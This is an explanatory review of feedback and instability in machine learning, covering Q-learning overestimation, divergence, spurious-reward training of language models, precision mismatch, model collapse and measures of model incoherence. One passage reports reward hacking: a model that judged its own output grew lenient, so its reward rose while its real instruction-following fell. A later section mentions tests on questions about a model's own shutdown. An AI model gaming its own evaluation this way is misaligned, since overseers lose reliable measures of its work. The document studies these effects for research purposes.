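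Bootstrapping passes the excess back to earlier states. Suppose an agent faces a long series of choices, each among ten worthless actions, and its estimates have new errors of the same size at each one. At the last choice, the maximum is 1.54 too high. One choice earlier, the targets already include an excess of 0.99 × 1.54, and taking another maximum adds 1.54, for a total of 3.06. Far from the end, the excess approaches 1.54/(1 − 0.99) = 154. This is the constant push from the first section, with r equal to 0.99.

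In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015) prove that errors need not be random to cause overestimation. If m actions are equally good and the errors in their estimated values sum to zero but have a mean square of C, the highest estimate is too high by at least √(C/(m−1)). They also fitted curves to exact values at some states and still found overestimates at states in between. In practice, the overestimates differ between states and actions, so they can change the agent's choices, which a uniform overestimate would not.

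The group then examined DQN, a neural network that learns Atari games by Q-learning, on six games with six seeds each. Its estimates were consistently higher than the rewards its policy earned. In two games the overestimation became extreme, and the scores fell when this extreme overestimation began.

Double Q-learning keeps two sets of estimates, each trained on different experiences. One selects the action and the other supplies its value. If the errors in the two sets are independent, the selected action is no more likely to have a positive error than a negative one in the second set, so the bias of 1.54 disappears. For DQN, van Hasselt and colleagues used an older copy of the network's weights as the second set. This made the estimates much more accurate and learning more stable. But the copy shares some of the current network's errors, and *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) describes the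 method as only a partial solution.

Experience can also correct an overestimate, because the agent tries the action and receives less than it expected. An agent that learns only from a fixed set of recordings never gets this correction.

### Values that grow without any noise

Most problems have too many states to keep a separate estimate for each, so the agent uses function approximation, which means computing the estimates with a formula or network whose weights are shared across many states. Agents also often learn off-policy, meaning from data that a different policy produced, such as recordings of their own earlier games. In their textbook, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto call the combination of function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy data the "deadly triad", because it can make the estimates grow without limit.

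Two states are enough to show this, as in an example from *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026). State 1 always leads to state 2, state 2 leads back to itself, and every reward is 0. Let the estimated values be w and 2w, so the right weight is 0. With γ = 0.99 and a step size of 0.1, the updates are

from state 1: w + 0.1 · (0.99 · 2w − w) = 1.098w

from state 2: w + 0.1 · 2 · (0.99 · 2w − 2w) = 0.996w

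In state 1, the target is almost twice the estimate. The update raises w to close the gap, but this also raises the target. An agent that follows the path leaves state 1 after one step and then stays in state 2, where updates slowly shrink w. If the data contain both states equally often, w grows by about 9% with every pair of updates. It grows whenever more than about 4% of the updates come from state 1.

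Leemon Baird published the best-known example in 1995. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a version with seven states and two actions. The rewards are again all 0, and the agent evaluates a policy that always moves to the seventh state. It uses data in which all seven states are equally common. The estimate for each of the first six states is twice that state's own weight, plus a shared weight. For the seventh, it is that state's own weight, plus twice the shared weight. Setting every weight to 0 would give the correct values.

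The seventh state's own weight usually starts at 10 and all the others at 1. The table shows the results for γ = 0.99 when each sweep updates all seven states together with a step size of 0.01.

| Sweeps | Shared weight | Estimate for each of the first six states | Estimate for the seventh state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 3.00 | 12.00 |
| 1 | 1.53 | 3.89 | 13.06 |
| 2 | 2.07 | 4.79 | 14.14 |
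| 100 | 143 | 241 | 295 |

The first six states have a target of about 12, well above their estimate of 3, so all six push the shared weight up. That weight counts double in the seventh state, so the target rises too. The seventh state pushes the other way, but only weakly, because its target is 1% below its estimate. In the long run the weights grow by 1.7% per sweep. Nothing in this calculation is random. If the weights started at 0 they would stay there, but almost any small perturbation would start the growth.

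In 1997, John Tsitsiklis and Benjamin Van Roy proved that bootstrapping is stable under two conditions. The estimates must be linear in the weights, as they are in both examples, and the agent must update each state as often as the policy it is evaluating would visit it in the long run. The next state then has the same probabilities as the current one, so its errors are no larger in mean square, and the factor γ shrinks them. Data from another policy can break this balance by including too many states whose successors have larger errors.

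*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) says that any two parts of the triad are safe together, but this is too simple for neural networks, which are not linear in their weights. *Learning to Play* (2026) cites an example in which learning diverges even though the agent uses data from its own policy.

*Reinforcement Learning* attributes the problem to bootstrapping, which does not generally minimise a fixed objective. The target moves with the weights, so there may be no loss that falls as the weights are updated and keeps the system near a solution. Baird's own remedy was to minimise the squared gap between estimate and target, treating both as functions of the weights. This guarantees convergence, but to a different solution.

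In practice the triad often does no harm. *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (2018) notes that DQN combines all three parts and still learned many Atari games. *Understanding, Predicting and Better Resolving Q-Value Divergence in Offline-RL* (2023) found that neural networks were stable even on Baird's problem, and that keeping the learned policy close to the one that produced the data can prevent divergence on other problems.

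### Early luck in policy gradients

Policy-gradient methods adjust the probabilities of actions directly. In the simplest version, each action becomes more likely in proportion to the reward that follows it. Suppose one action always gives a reward of 2 and another always gives 1. Both are positive, so the agent becomes more likely to repeat whichever action it happens to choose. Early choices can have lasting effects, as in Pólya's urn, even though one action is better.

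*Beyond variance reduction* (2020) proves that an agent using the natural policy gradient can choose the worse of two actions forever. This method divides each update by the probability of the chosen action, so rare actions cause larger changes. Suppose the better action starts with a probability of 0.5 and the step size is 1. If the agent keeps choosing the worse action, the probability of the better one falls to 0.12, then 0.04, then 0.015, and then by a factor of about 2.7 each time. Because these probabilities have a finite sum, the chance that the agent never tries the better action is greater than zero. It is 41% in this example and about 0.2% with a step size of 0.1.

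*Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (2021) measures how quickly an algorithm commits to an action that it keeps sampling, and proves that the algorithm is certain to converge to the best action only if it commits slowly to the others. If the probability of the better action falls only as 1/t, the sum of these probabilities over all steps is infinite, and the agent is certain to try the action again eventually. The ordinary policy gradient commits at about this rate in the two-action example.

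A baseline can also prevent lock-in. The algorithm subtracts a typical reward, such as the average under the current policy, before each update. When both actions are equally likely, the baseline is 1.5, so the worse action's reward becomes −0.5, and choosing that action makes it less likely. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) shows that such a baseline can ensure the natural policy gradient converges to the best policy.

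### Language models trained on random rewards

Developers use policy gradients to train language models to reason. The model writes several answers to a mathematics problem, a program checks the final results, and training makes the correct answers more likely. A common algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), uses the average reward of all the answers to the same problem as a baseline and subtracts it from each answer's reward.

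Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, tested how much the rewards matter by replacing them with increasingly useless ones. Their main model was Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model with 7 billion weights. Before this training, it solved 49.4% of the problems in the MATH-500 test. Correct rewards raised this by 29.1 percentage points, rewards for certain wrong answers by 24.1, and rewards assigned by coin flip by 21.4.

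General-purpose Qwen2.5 models improved clearly with several flawed rewards, including rewards for wrong answers, but Llama and OLMo2 models mostly gained little from them or got worse.

Shao and colleagues attribute much of this difference to Qwen2.5-Math-7B's habit of writing Python code in its answers and then predicting the output, since it cannot run the code. The last column of the table shows the effect, without any training, of making each model start its answer by saying that it will use Python.

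| Model | Answers with code | Accuracy with code | Accuracy without code | Overall accuracy before and after the Python instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 65% | 60.9% | 28.0% | 49.4% → 64.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92% | 39.9% | 61.5% | 41.6% → 22.2% |
| OLMo2-7B-SFT | 98% | 21.0% | 40.0% | 21.4% → 18.6% |
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% | – | 36.8% | 36.8% → 15.2% |

Random rewards raised the share of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers that contained code to as much as 95.6%. Such rewards are as likely to raise an answer's probability as to lower it, so the average update should be zero, and it is not obvious why they would favour any kind of answer.

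The proposed cause is clipping, a limit on how far training can change a token's probability using one batch of answers. This is different from the gradient clipping used against loss spikes. Once a token's probability exceeds 1.2 times its original value, further upward pushes have no effect, but downward pushes still do. Below 0.8 times the original value, only upward pushes have an effect. A token that starts at 2% reaches the upper limit at 2.4%. A token that starts at 85% would have to reach 102%, which is impossible, so clipping never blocks its upward pushes. Random pushes therefore tend to favour tokens that were already likely.

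When Shao and colleagues removed clipping, random rewards no longer reliably improved performance. Some runs improved and others got worse, depending on the seed. Shao and colleagues left the exact mechanism open in the first version of their paper, but presented clipping bias as the explanation in their 2026 revision.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute this. In their runs with the same model, clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and accuracy often improved without clipping and could fall with it. They also calculated that the ordinary part of the update was at least 17 times as large as the part due to clipping. Clipping could still matter despite this ratio, because random rewards make the ordinary part average zero. If clipping always pushed in the same direction, its accumulated effect would match that of the ordinary part after about 300 updates,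 even at one seventeenth the size.

Oertell, Zhan and colleagues provide independent evidence that GRPO favours behaviour that is already likely. They found this bias in a simple choice problem without a language model, where REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method, did not show it. When language models were trained with random rewards, GRPO considerably raised or lowered their reasoning accuracy, while accuracy stayed flat with two other algorithms, RLOO and REBEL.

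Another dispute is about memorisation. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues that Qwen2.5 saw common test problems during pre-training. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), which reviews the debate, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of their text, against 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. On newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards gave steady gains. So random rewards might have made the model recall answers more often instead of reasoning better.

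Chen and colleagues reply that a version of Llama trained on a stronger model's outputs also improved with random rewards. In a run without clipping, its accuracy rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, before the gradients exploded around step 150. But Chen and colleagues acknowledge that both the original Llama and the stronger model showed signs of having seen MATH-500, so this result does not rule out memorisation.

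*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) gives better evidence that the effect is not limited to memorised training problems. It replaced the problems with random tokens, kept an instruction to solve a mathematics problem, and assigned rewards by coin flip. After 500 steps, an OLMo-2 model's accuracy on held-out problems had risen from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. The result was very different without the instruction. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern.

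The size of the original gain is also in doubt. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting accuracies in several such papers with official or standardised results and argued that the papers had measured them too low. *Spurious Rewards*, a summary on the chip company Graphcore's research blog, makes a rough adjustment that cuts the gain from random rewards from 21.4 points to about 5. This fits the table, where a single sentence about Python raised accuracy by 15 points without any training.

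*Checking the Checkers* describes the cause as unresolved because the studies use different prompts, clipping and models. None of the proposed explanations requires random rewards to carry information about the right answer. Whether the model improves depends on which habits training strengthens, and random rewards do not correct bad ones.

### When the sampling and training programs disagree

Reinforcement learning for language models usually involves two programs. One is optimised to generate answers quickly, and the other calculates the gradients. They use the same weights but carry out and round the calculations differently, so they assign slightly different probabilities to the same text. The answers therefore come from a slightly different policy than the one being trained, which makes the data off-policy.

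The differences add up over a long answer. Suppose the two programs' probabilities for each token differ by an independent random error of about 1%. Over 8,000 tokens, their probabilities for the whole answer would typically differ by a factor of 2.4. The average gradient is then wrong, even if the rounding errors average zero.

In *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025) attribute the mismatch to the BF16 number format. The next number BF16 can represent after 1 is about 1.008, compared with about 1.001 in FP16, which also uses 16 bits. FP16 covers a much smaller range of magnitudes, so training must temporarily scale up the loss to keep small gradients from rounding to zero. In their measurements, FP16 made the mismatch over whole answers about 24 times smaller.

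The alternative is to keep BF16 and correct the gradient with importance weights. If the training program assigns an answer twice the probability that the sampling program did, that answer's gradient counts double. This makes the average gradient correct, but a few answers with very large weights can dominate an update. Practical versions therefore cap the weights or discard answers whose weights exceed a limit. Others weight each token separately, which is less noisy but leaves some bias.

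Qi and colleagues tested these methods on 1,460 mathematics problems that a model with 1.5 billion weights could already solve between 20% and 80% of the time. A sound algorithm should get close to 100% on such problems. They ran the tests with two software packages, and the first two rows give the peak accuracy with each.

| Method | Format | Highest training accuracy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
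| GRPO without correction | BF16 | 73% and 84% | collapsed |
| GRPO with a weight for each token | BF16 | 82% and 88% | collapsed |
| GRPO with a weight for each answer, discarding those above 3 | BF16 | 95% | stable but slow |
| Basic policy gradient with a weight for each answer | FP16 | 99% | stable |

On AIME 2024, a harder competition test, the best BF16 method reached 34% and FP16 reached 39%. With FP16, the differences between algorithms almost disappeared, and its advantage also held for a 14-billion-weight model and for a model that uses only some of its weights for each token. In the GRPO versions, importance weights increased the computation needed for training by about 25%. Generating answers in 32-bit precision while training in BF16 also prevented collapse, but made generation nearly three times slower.

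In the runs that collapsed, the mismatch grew beforehand, until one program gave some tokens a probability close to 1 while the other gave them a probability close to 0. Training had therefore moved the weights to a region where the same rounding caused much larger differences. In reinforcement learning, the damaged model also generates the answers used for its next updates, whereas a loss spike in pre-training leaves the data unchanged.

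*Beyond Precision* (2026) challenges the diagnosis. In its test, an FP16 run collapsed much like the BF16 runs, while a schedule that lowered the step size in response to answer length kept training stable in both formats. The paper concludes that the mismatch is a problem of optimisation as well as precision.

The two results may be compatible. In Sun and colleagues' experiments with image classifiers, rounding errors grew above a certain step size and faded below it. If the same holds here, FP16 makes the initial perturbation smaller, and a smaller step size stops it from growing. If each update still amplified the perturbation, making it smaller would only delay a collapse, which could explain why FP16 was enough in one set of experiments and not in the other. Testing this directly would require varying precision and step size together on the same model, which neither paper does.

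## Models trained on the output of earlier models

In reinforcement learning, a damaged model writes the answers used for its own next updates. A slower version of this loop occurs when people publish a model's output and the next model is trained on a collection of text or images that includes it. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) calls the resulting degeneration model collapse. At first the models lose rare kinds of content. Later their output bears little resemblance to the original data and often has much less variety.

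### A bell curve fitted to its own samples

If you draw 100 numbers from a bell curve, fit a new bell curve to them, and repeat with 100 numbers drawn from the new curve, the standard fitting method shrinks the variance on average. This method, maximum likelihood, picks the curve that makes the observed numbers most probable. It estimates the variance as the average squared distance of the numbers from their own mean. The numbers lie slightly closer to their own mean than to the true one, so on average the estimate is only 99% of the previous curve's variance. After 100 generations, the expected variance is about 37% of the original.

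The mean drifts as the curves narrow, and on average the variance they lose reappears as differences between runs. If many people started from the same curve and repeated the loop for long enough, each would end up with practically a single number, and these numbers would be spread as widely as the original data.

Dividing by 99 instead of 100 makes each estimate of the variance right on average, but the variance still shrinks to zero. A single estimate is typically about 14% above or below the true value. A rise of 14% followed by a fall of 14% leaves 98% of the variance after two generations, a loss of about 1% per generation. The table shows the mean and median share of the original variance that remains across many runs.

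| Generations | Maximum likelihood, average | Maximum likelihood, typical run | Unbiased estimate, average | Unbiased estimate, typical run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 82% | 100% | 90% |
| 100 | 37% | 13% | 100% | 36% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 0.0000002% | 100% | 0.004% |

With the unbiased estimate, a few runs with enormous variance keep the average variance at 100% of its original value, while nearly all the other runs collapse. Shumailov and colleagues prove that the variance in this case goes to zero with probability 1, even if the original data did not follow a bell curve. *Context Collapse* (2026) argues that results about what happens with probability 1 are more informative about model collapse than averages are.

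*On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models* (Bertrand, Bose and colleagues, 2023) points out that larger samples slow the loss of variance. With 10,000 numbers per generation, the expected variance takes 10,000 generations to fall to 37% of its initial value.

### Genetic drift

Population geneticists studied the same process long before language models existed. In the Wright–Fisher model, each generation is a random sample of the previous one, so some variants become more common by chance while others disappear. *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (2026) notes that resampling a model's training data matches this process exactly.

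Suppose one document in a collection of 1,000 describes a rare disease, and each new collection consists of 1,000 random draws, with replacement, from the previous one. The document has a 37% chance of being missing from the first new collection and an 84% chance of being gone after ten generations. A topic with 50 documents has a 0.02% chance of disappearing in that time. Once a document is lost, later draws cannot restore it. Eventually the collection contains 1,000 copies of a single document, and each original document is equally likely to be the one that survives.

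Total collapse takes a long time, however. *Position* (2025), a paper on what model collapse means, points out that the expected time to total collapse grows in proportion to the number of samples per generation, so with a million samples it is on the order of a million generations. The paper concludes that this simple model, taken at face value, implies virtually no present threat of total collapse. Rare content can still disappear much sooner.

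Real models do not copy their data exactly. In *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, small neural networks that generate sequences gave some probability to items they had never seen. The networks lost variety more slowly than genetic drift predicts, but they also preserved spurious items.

### A language model trained on its predecessor's text

Shumailov and colleagues published the first widely noted result on model collapse in *Nature*. They fine-tuned OPT-125m, a language model with 125 million weights, on a collection of Wikipedia articles called wikitext2. They then gave the fine-tuned model each block of 64 tokens from the original text and had it generate the next 64, which produced a synthetic data set of the same size. They trained the next model on this set and repeated the procedure for nine generations.

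Fine-tuning on the real articles lowered the model's perplexity on real text from 115 to 34. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens the model is choosing between. When later generations trained on synthetic text alone, perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points. When each generation also received a random 10% of the original data, performance declined only slightly. But the runs with original data also trained for ten epochs instead of five, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of keeping the data.

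Given a passage about the design of medieval church towers, the ninth-generation model wrote a list of jackrabbits with tails of various colours. Later generations produced more text that was likely under the original model, but also more text that the original model would almost never have produced.

The models wrote their text with beam search, which was probably a cause along with sampling noise. Beam search looks for the most probable continuation, so it biased every generation towards common phrasing, on top of the random drift. The group also penalised repeated phrases to try to rule them out as the cause, but perplexity then doubled.

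### Adding data instead of replacing it

In these loops, each generation's data replace most or all of the previous data. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, argue that data accumulate in practice, and compare the two cases in linear regression. The first model learns from T examples with d input variables, whose answers contain noise of variance σ². Each later model learns from answers that earlier models generated, with fresh noise of the same size. After n generations, the expected test error is

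replacing: σ²d/(T − d − 1) · n

accumulating: σ²d/(T − d − 1) · (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

The sum in the second formula never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. Under accumulation, the data from generation n make up only 1/n of the collection, so their noise shifts the model by 1/n as much and adds 1/n² as much squared error.

Accumulation also makes the dataset larger, which could explain the benefit by itself. The middle column of the table shows a control in which the dataset grows at the same rate but comes entirely from the latest model. All values are multiples of the first model's error.

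| Generations | Replace | Replace with a growing synthetic set | Accumulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 7.5 | 1.64 |

Adding each model's output to the existing training data, rather than replacing that data, limits the error but does not correct it. As in Pólya's urn, new data have less and less influence, but nothing removes the noise from early generations.

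Gerstgrasser and colleagues also trained language models with 9 million to 125 million weights on short children's stories, starting each generation from new random weights. The test loss rose over the generations when they replaced the earlier data with each model's output, and stayed level or fell when they added the output to the earlier data. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the stories used as real data. Sampling at a lower temperature, which favours likely words, made the loss rise faster.

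Accumulation worked less well for variational autoencoders, a type of image generator, trained on photographs of faces. The error still rose, but more slowly than with replacement. The generated faces continued to vary in major features such as gender but stopped varying in details such as glasses.

### How much real data the loop needs

Mixing in real data can correct errors that training on synthetic data alone would not. If each model estimates a mean from 10% real and 90% synthetic data, the deviation from the true mean shrinks by a factor of 0.9 (the share of synthetic data) each generation, apart from sampling noise.

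Bertrand and colleagues prove a more general result for models trained by maximum likelihood, with all the original data kept in every generation. Let λ be the number of synthetic examples per real one. The loop is stable near the best possible model if

λ · (1 + Lε/h) < 1/2

Here ε is the distance between the real data and the best model of the chosen type, h is a lower limit on the curvature of the training objective at that model, and L limits how quickly the curvature changes from one data point to another. If the model type can match the data perfectly, ε is 0 and real data must make up more than two thirds of the mixture. The proof assumes unlimited data. With finite samples, the models stay near the best one but may not reach it.

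The condition is sufficient but may not be necessary. The loop for the mean, for example, is stable with any share of real data above zero. In Bertrand and colleagues' experiments, an image generator trained on CIFAR-10 remained stable with equal amounts of real and synthetic data. On photographs of faces, the same type of generator was stable only when real images outnumbered synthetic ones by more than two to one. Training on synthetic images alone failed in both cases.

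A fixed set of real data pulls the models towards that set, including its accidental peculiarities. Wang, Niu and Li (2026), in *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?*, consider a loop in which each round adds new real data and keeps all the old data. The error depends on a, the share of real data in each round, and on p, where a model trained only on n real examples would have an error of order n^(−p). After t rounds, the error is at most of order t^(−a) or t^(−p), whichever is larger, apart from a logarithmic factor when a equals p.

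The error therefore goes to zero, but perhaps very slowly. With p = 0.5, halving the error bound takes four times as many rounds if 60% of the data is real, and about 1,000 times as many if only 10% is. Correction in the 10% case is as slow as it is for Robbins–Monro with steps of 1/n and a curvature of 0.1.

To test this on language, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a GPT model with 125 million weights for 50 rounds. Without real data, the variety of its output fell almost to zero. With 10% real data, variety remained high and its predictions of real text kept improving. The test differs from the theorem in that each round trained only on new data, so earlier data influenced later rounds only through the weights.

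### Which loop describes actual training data

Wang and colleagues consider their loop the closest to the web, where old pages stay in archives while both people and models add new ones. The growth of training sets also fits accumulation better than replacement. Gerstgrasser and colleagues cite the Llama language models, whose training data grew from 1.4 trillion tokens in the first version to 15 trillion in the third.

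But nobody outside the companies knows the share of real data in current training sets. *Dream machine* (2026), an essay on creative work, cites Graphite's estimate of a roughly equal split between human and AI authorship, and notes that most companies do not disclose how much synthetic text they filter out. Wang and colleagues' theorem also assumes that the share of real data stays constant, and the restoring force weakens if it falls over time.

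Text on the web is also messier than the theory assumes. People edit and select model output before they publish it, and many texts have both a human and an AI author, so they fit neither category. Companies then select the data again and train with human feedback. Wang and colleagues say these steps could strengthen or weaken the effects of contamination. Their theorem also does not directly cover cross-entropy, the loss normally used to train language models.

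Some researchers are more pessimistic. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) says that even a small proportion of synthetic data can cause collapse, that larger models are more prone to amplify it, and that recovery is nearly impossible. Part of the disagreement is over what "model collapse" means. Gerstgrasser and colleagues found at least four definitions in the literature, and their own requires the error to grow without limit. In their linear regression, accumulating data leaves the error up to 64% higher than the first model's. This isn't collapse by their definition, but a developer could reasonably consider it damage.

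Companies also train models on the output of other companies' models. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) studies networks of models that train on each other's output. Whether a model collapses depends on whether errors can reach it from models that lack a stable source of data. A model trained only on synthetic data can remain stable if the model that produced the data has a stable source. The share of synthetic data in a model's training set is therefore, by itself, a poor measure of its risk of collapse.

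### Correcting or filtering the synthetic data

Developers rarely train on everything a model generates. *Self-Correcting Self-Consuming Loops for Generative Model Training* (2024) adds a step that corrects each synthetic example before the next model learns from it. The paper proves that an ideal correction makes the loop exponentially more stable. In a test on generated human movements, a model corrected each movement by imitating it in a physics simulator. The loop avoided collapse even with a high ratio of synthetic to real data.

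A filter can act as a restoring force without changing any example. Suppose a model generates numbers around 1 with a standard deviation of 1, and a filter keeps only those between −2 and 2. It removes far more high numbers than low ones, so the average of the remaining numbers is about 0.72. If the filter keeps only numbers between −1 and 1, the average is about 0.28. The next model, trained on the remaining numbers, therefore has an average closer to 0, the centre of the filter, and a stricter filter moves it there faster.

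In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) prove a result of this kind for linear regression. Without a filter, an update leaves a deviation unchanged on average, so the model follows a random walk. With a filter, each round shrinks the model's distance to what they call the verifier's knowledge centre, the answer the filter treats as correct. If the number of accepted examples keeps growing, the noise also fades and the model converges to that centre.

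They also trained an image generator on only 500 handwritten digits, then retrained it on its own output for 40 rounds, keeping the 10% of images that a second network rated most realistic. The best result had an FID of 21.17 (lower is better), compared with 17.56 for a generator trained on all 60,000 real images. Retraining without the filter made the images much worse. But the strongest filter had been trained on the 60,000 real images, so it passed on information from real data that the generator had never seen.

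### When the filter is wrong

The filter's centre may differ from the truth. Suppose the right value is 0, the filter's centre is 0.2, and each round removes 10% of the distance to that centre. A model that starts at −1 reaches the right value after 17 rounds, then moves past it and settles at 0.2. A model that starts at 0.1 gets worse from the first round. In Yi and colleagues' experiment with digits, when filters were trained on fewer real images, image quality levelled off early or even declined. Real data can also be biased. Wang and colleagues show that if every round's real data share a fixed bias, the loop converges to the biased distribution. If the bias in new data fades, later rounds can correct the early error.

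*Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) examines a smaller model that learns from outputs accepted by a stronger one. Errors that the stronger model accepts set a minimum error rate that persists from round to round. Measurements inside the loop do not reveal these errors because they rely on the same verifier. *The Verifier is the Curriculum* (2026) tests how much such errors matter in self-training on code by changing the filter while keeping the optimiser fixed. It attributes the differences in results to the filter's precision, the share of accepted outputs that are correct.

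A filter may also let errors through if it checks only final answers. *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers* (2026) gives the example of a solution that includes the false step 9 × 5 = 50 but ends with the correct answer, 45. Such a filter keeps the solution, and the next model trains on the false step. The paper's method recalculates every step and rejects the solution.

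The problem is worse when a model checks its own output, because the same biases can affect both the answer and the check. In *Soft-SVeRL* (2026), a model used the same weights to generate answers and to judge whether they met a list of requirements. Training could raise the reward by improving the answers or by making the judge more lenient. Without safeguards, the judge came to approve almost everything, and the model's score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, fell by about 19 points in 400 steps.

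## Measurements of inconsistency in finished models

Once training has ended, researchers can ask a model the same question many times and see whether it repeats its mistakes. Hägele and colleagues did this to test a 2023 conjecture by one of them, Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, that more intelligent agents tend to be less coherent, meaning that their behaviour is less consistently directed at a single goal. Many arguments about the dangers of AI assume that a very intelligent system would pursue its goal consistently, even if the goal were wrong. Sohl-Dickstein thought such a system would more likely be a "hot mess", as he considers people to be.

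### Ranking sixty entities

Sohl-Dickstein first tested the idea with a survey of 14 acquaintances who had done research in neuroscience or machine learning. He did not tell them his hypothesis. Four of them listed 60 entities, covering machine learning models, non-human organisms, well-known people and institutions. Five people then ranked all 60 by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. Entities that ranked higher for intelligence tended to rank lower for coherence within each of three groups: living creatures, organisations and machine learning models.

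Sohl-Dickstein called the survey a pilot. The participants largely agreed about intelligence but differed widely about coherence, perhaps because the question combined several ideas. It asked whether an entity pursues one fixed goal, whether its goals are consistent, and whether it undermines itself. A university has more goals than a thermostat but does not necessarily undermine itself. He also pointed out that people may understand less of what a clever animal is doing. A crow could then seem less coherent than a sea anemone even if it isn't.

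Even if the conjecture is right, less coherent agents can be more effective. If an agent's abilities double while the share that serves its goal falls from 80% to 60%, the agent still achieves 50% more than before.

### A worked example of error-incoherence

Hägele and colleagues used repeated measurements instead of opinions. One of their methods, the Brier score, represents each multiple-choice answer as a list of numbers, with 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the others. The error is the squared distance between this list and the list for the right answer.

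Suppose the right answer is A, and a model chooses A six times and B four times. Its average answer is 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B, so the squared bias is 0.4² + 0.4² = 0.32. The variance, which is the average squared distance of the individual answers from this average, is 0.48. The total error is therefore 0.80, and error-incoherence, the share of the error that is variance, is 60%. For a set of questions, Hägele and colleagues divide the sum of the variances by the sum of the errors.

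| Times the model chooses B in ten attempts | Squared bias | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.00 | 0 | 2.00 | 0% |
| 4 | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.80 | 60% |
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 90% |

From the second row to the third, the model becomes more accurate and its answers vary less, yet its error-incoherence rises. On a single question with only two competing answers, this measure equals the share of right answers. Over many questions, the measure tracks accuracy less closely, because the questions a model usually gets wrong contribute most of the total error.

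The main results for multiple-choice questions use a logarithmic version, in which the error is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the right answer. Suppose there are two options, and the model gives the right one a probability of 90% on one attempt and 10% on another. The average error is 1.20. The central answer is the geometric mean of the probabilities, rescaled to sum to 1, which here gives 50% to each option. Its error of 0.69 is the bias term, and the remaining 0.51, or 42% of the total, is variance.

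*An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) shows that this version gives odd results when a model answers with a single letter. The central answer then lies almost entirely on the most common letter. If that letter is right, nearly all of the error on the question counts as variance, no matter how rarely the model answers wrongly. In the main results of Hägele and colleagues, the models from Anthropic and OpenAI gave probabilities instead of letters, which should reduce this effect. Hägele and colleagues also report the same trends with the Brier score and with single-letter answers.

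The models were Anthropic's Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open Qwen3 family with up to 32 billion parameters. All reason at length before answering. The tasks included graduate-level science questions from GPQA, the MMLU test of general knowledge, and questions about safety topics such as the model's own shutdown. In SWE-bench, agents had to fix bugs in real software, and the error was the share of tests that the resulting program failed.

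Hägele and colleagues collected at least 30 answers per question. On GPQA and MMLU, they used ten sets of example questions in the prompt and collected three answers with each. The variance on these tests therefore includes sensitivity to the prompt as well as random sampling.

### Longer reasoning and less consistent mistakes

Hägele and colleagues found that errors were more incoherent on questions that the models reasoned about for longer and on SWE-bench tasks that took more actions. They could not calculate bias for safety questions that the models answered in their own words, because those questions had no right answer, but the answers usually varied more after longer reasoning.

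Models reason longer about harder questions, so difficulty could explain this pattern. To check, the group split the answers to each question at their median length. The longer answers had substantially higher error-incoherence than the shorter ones, although their accuracy was similar. Splitting the SWE-bench runs by number of actions gave the same result.

This comparison rules out differences in difficulty between questions as the explanation, but it doesn't show that length causes inconsistency. When Hägele and colleagues gave the models a larger reasoning budget, accuracy improved and error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. If each extra step of reasoning added variance by itself, a larger budget should have raised error-incoherence. Perhaps a model reasons longer on attempts where it has already reached an uncertain position.

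*Value Leakage* (2026), which examines how a model's own values influence its numerical estimates, describes a similar problem in a newer model. In Claude Opus 4.7, longer reasoning was associated with less bias on eight of nine questions. But most models reasoned longer when their first estimate fell on what the paper calls the "bad" side of a threshold. The first estimate could explain both the longer reasoning and the lower bias, so the paper warns against concluding that longer reasoning prevents bias.

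### Larger models

Hägele and colleagues gave the same MMLU questions to Qwen3 models of different sizes. They grouped the questions by difficulty, measured by how long the largest model reasoned about each one. Larger models were more accurate in every group. As model size increased, error-incoherence fell on easy questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest ones, although this last trend was noisy.

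This happened because bias fell at a similar rate in all groups, while variance fell much more slowly on hard questions. For example, if squared bias falls from 8 to 1 and variance from 2 to 1, error-incoherence rises from 20% to 50%, even though the total error drops from 10 to 2 and the answers vary less.

Results on GPQA were similar. The group also tested two other model families on MMLU. On the hardest questions, larger Gemma3 models were also more incoherent, but larger Llama3 models were not. For Qwen3, reasoning length predicted error-incoherence better than model size did.

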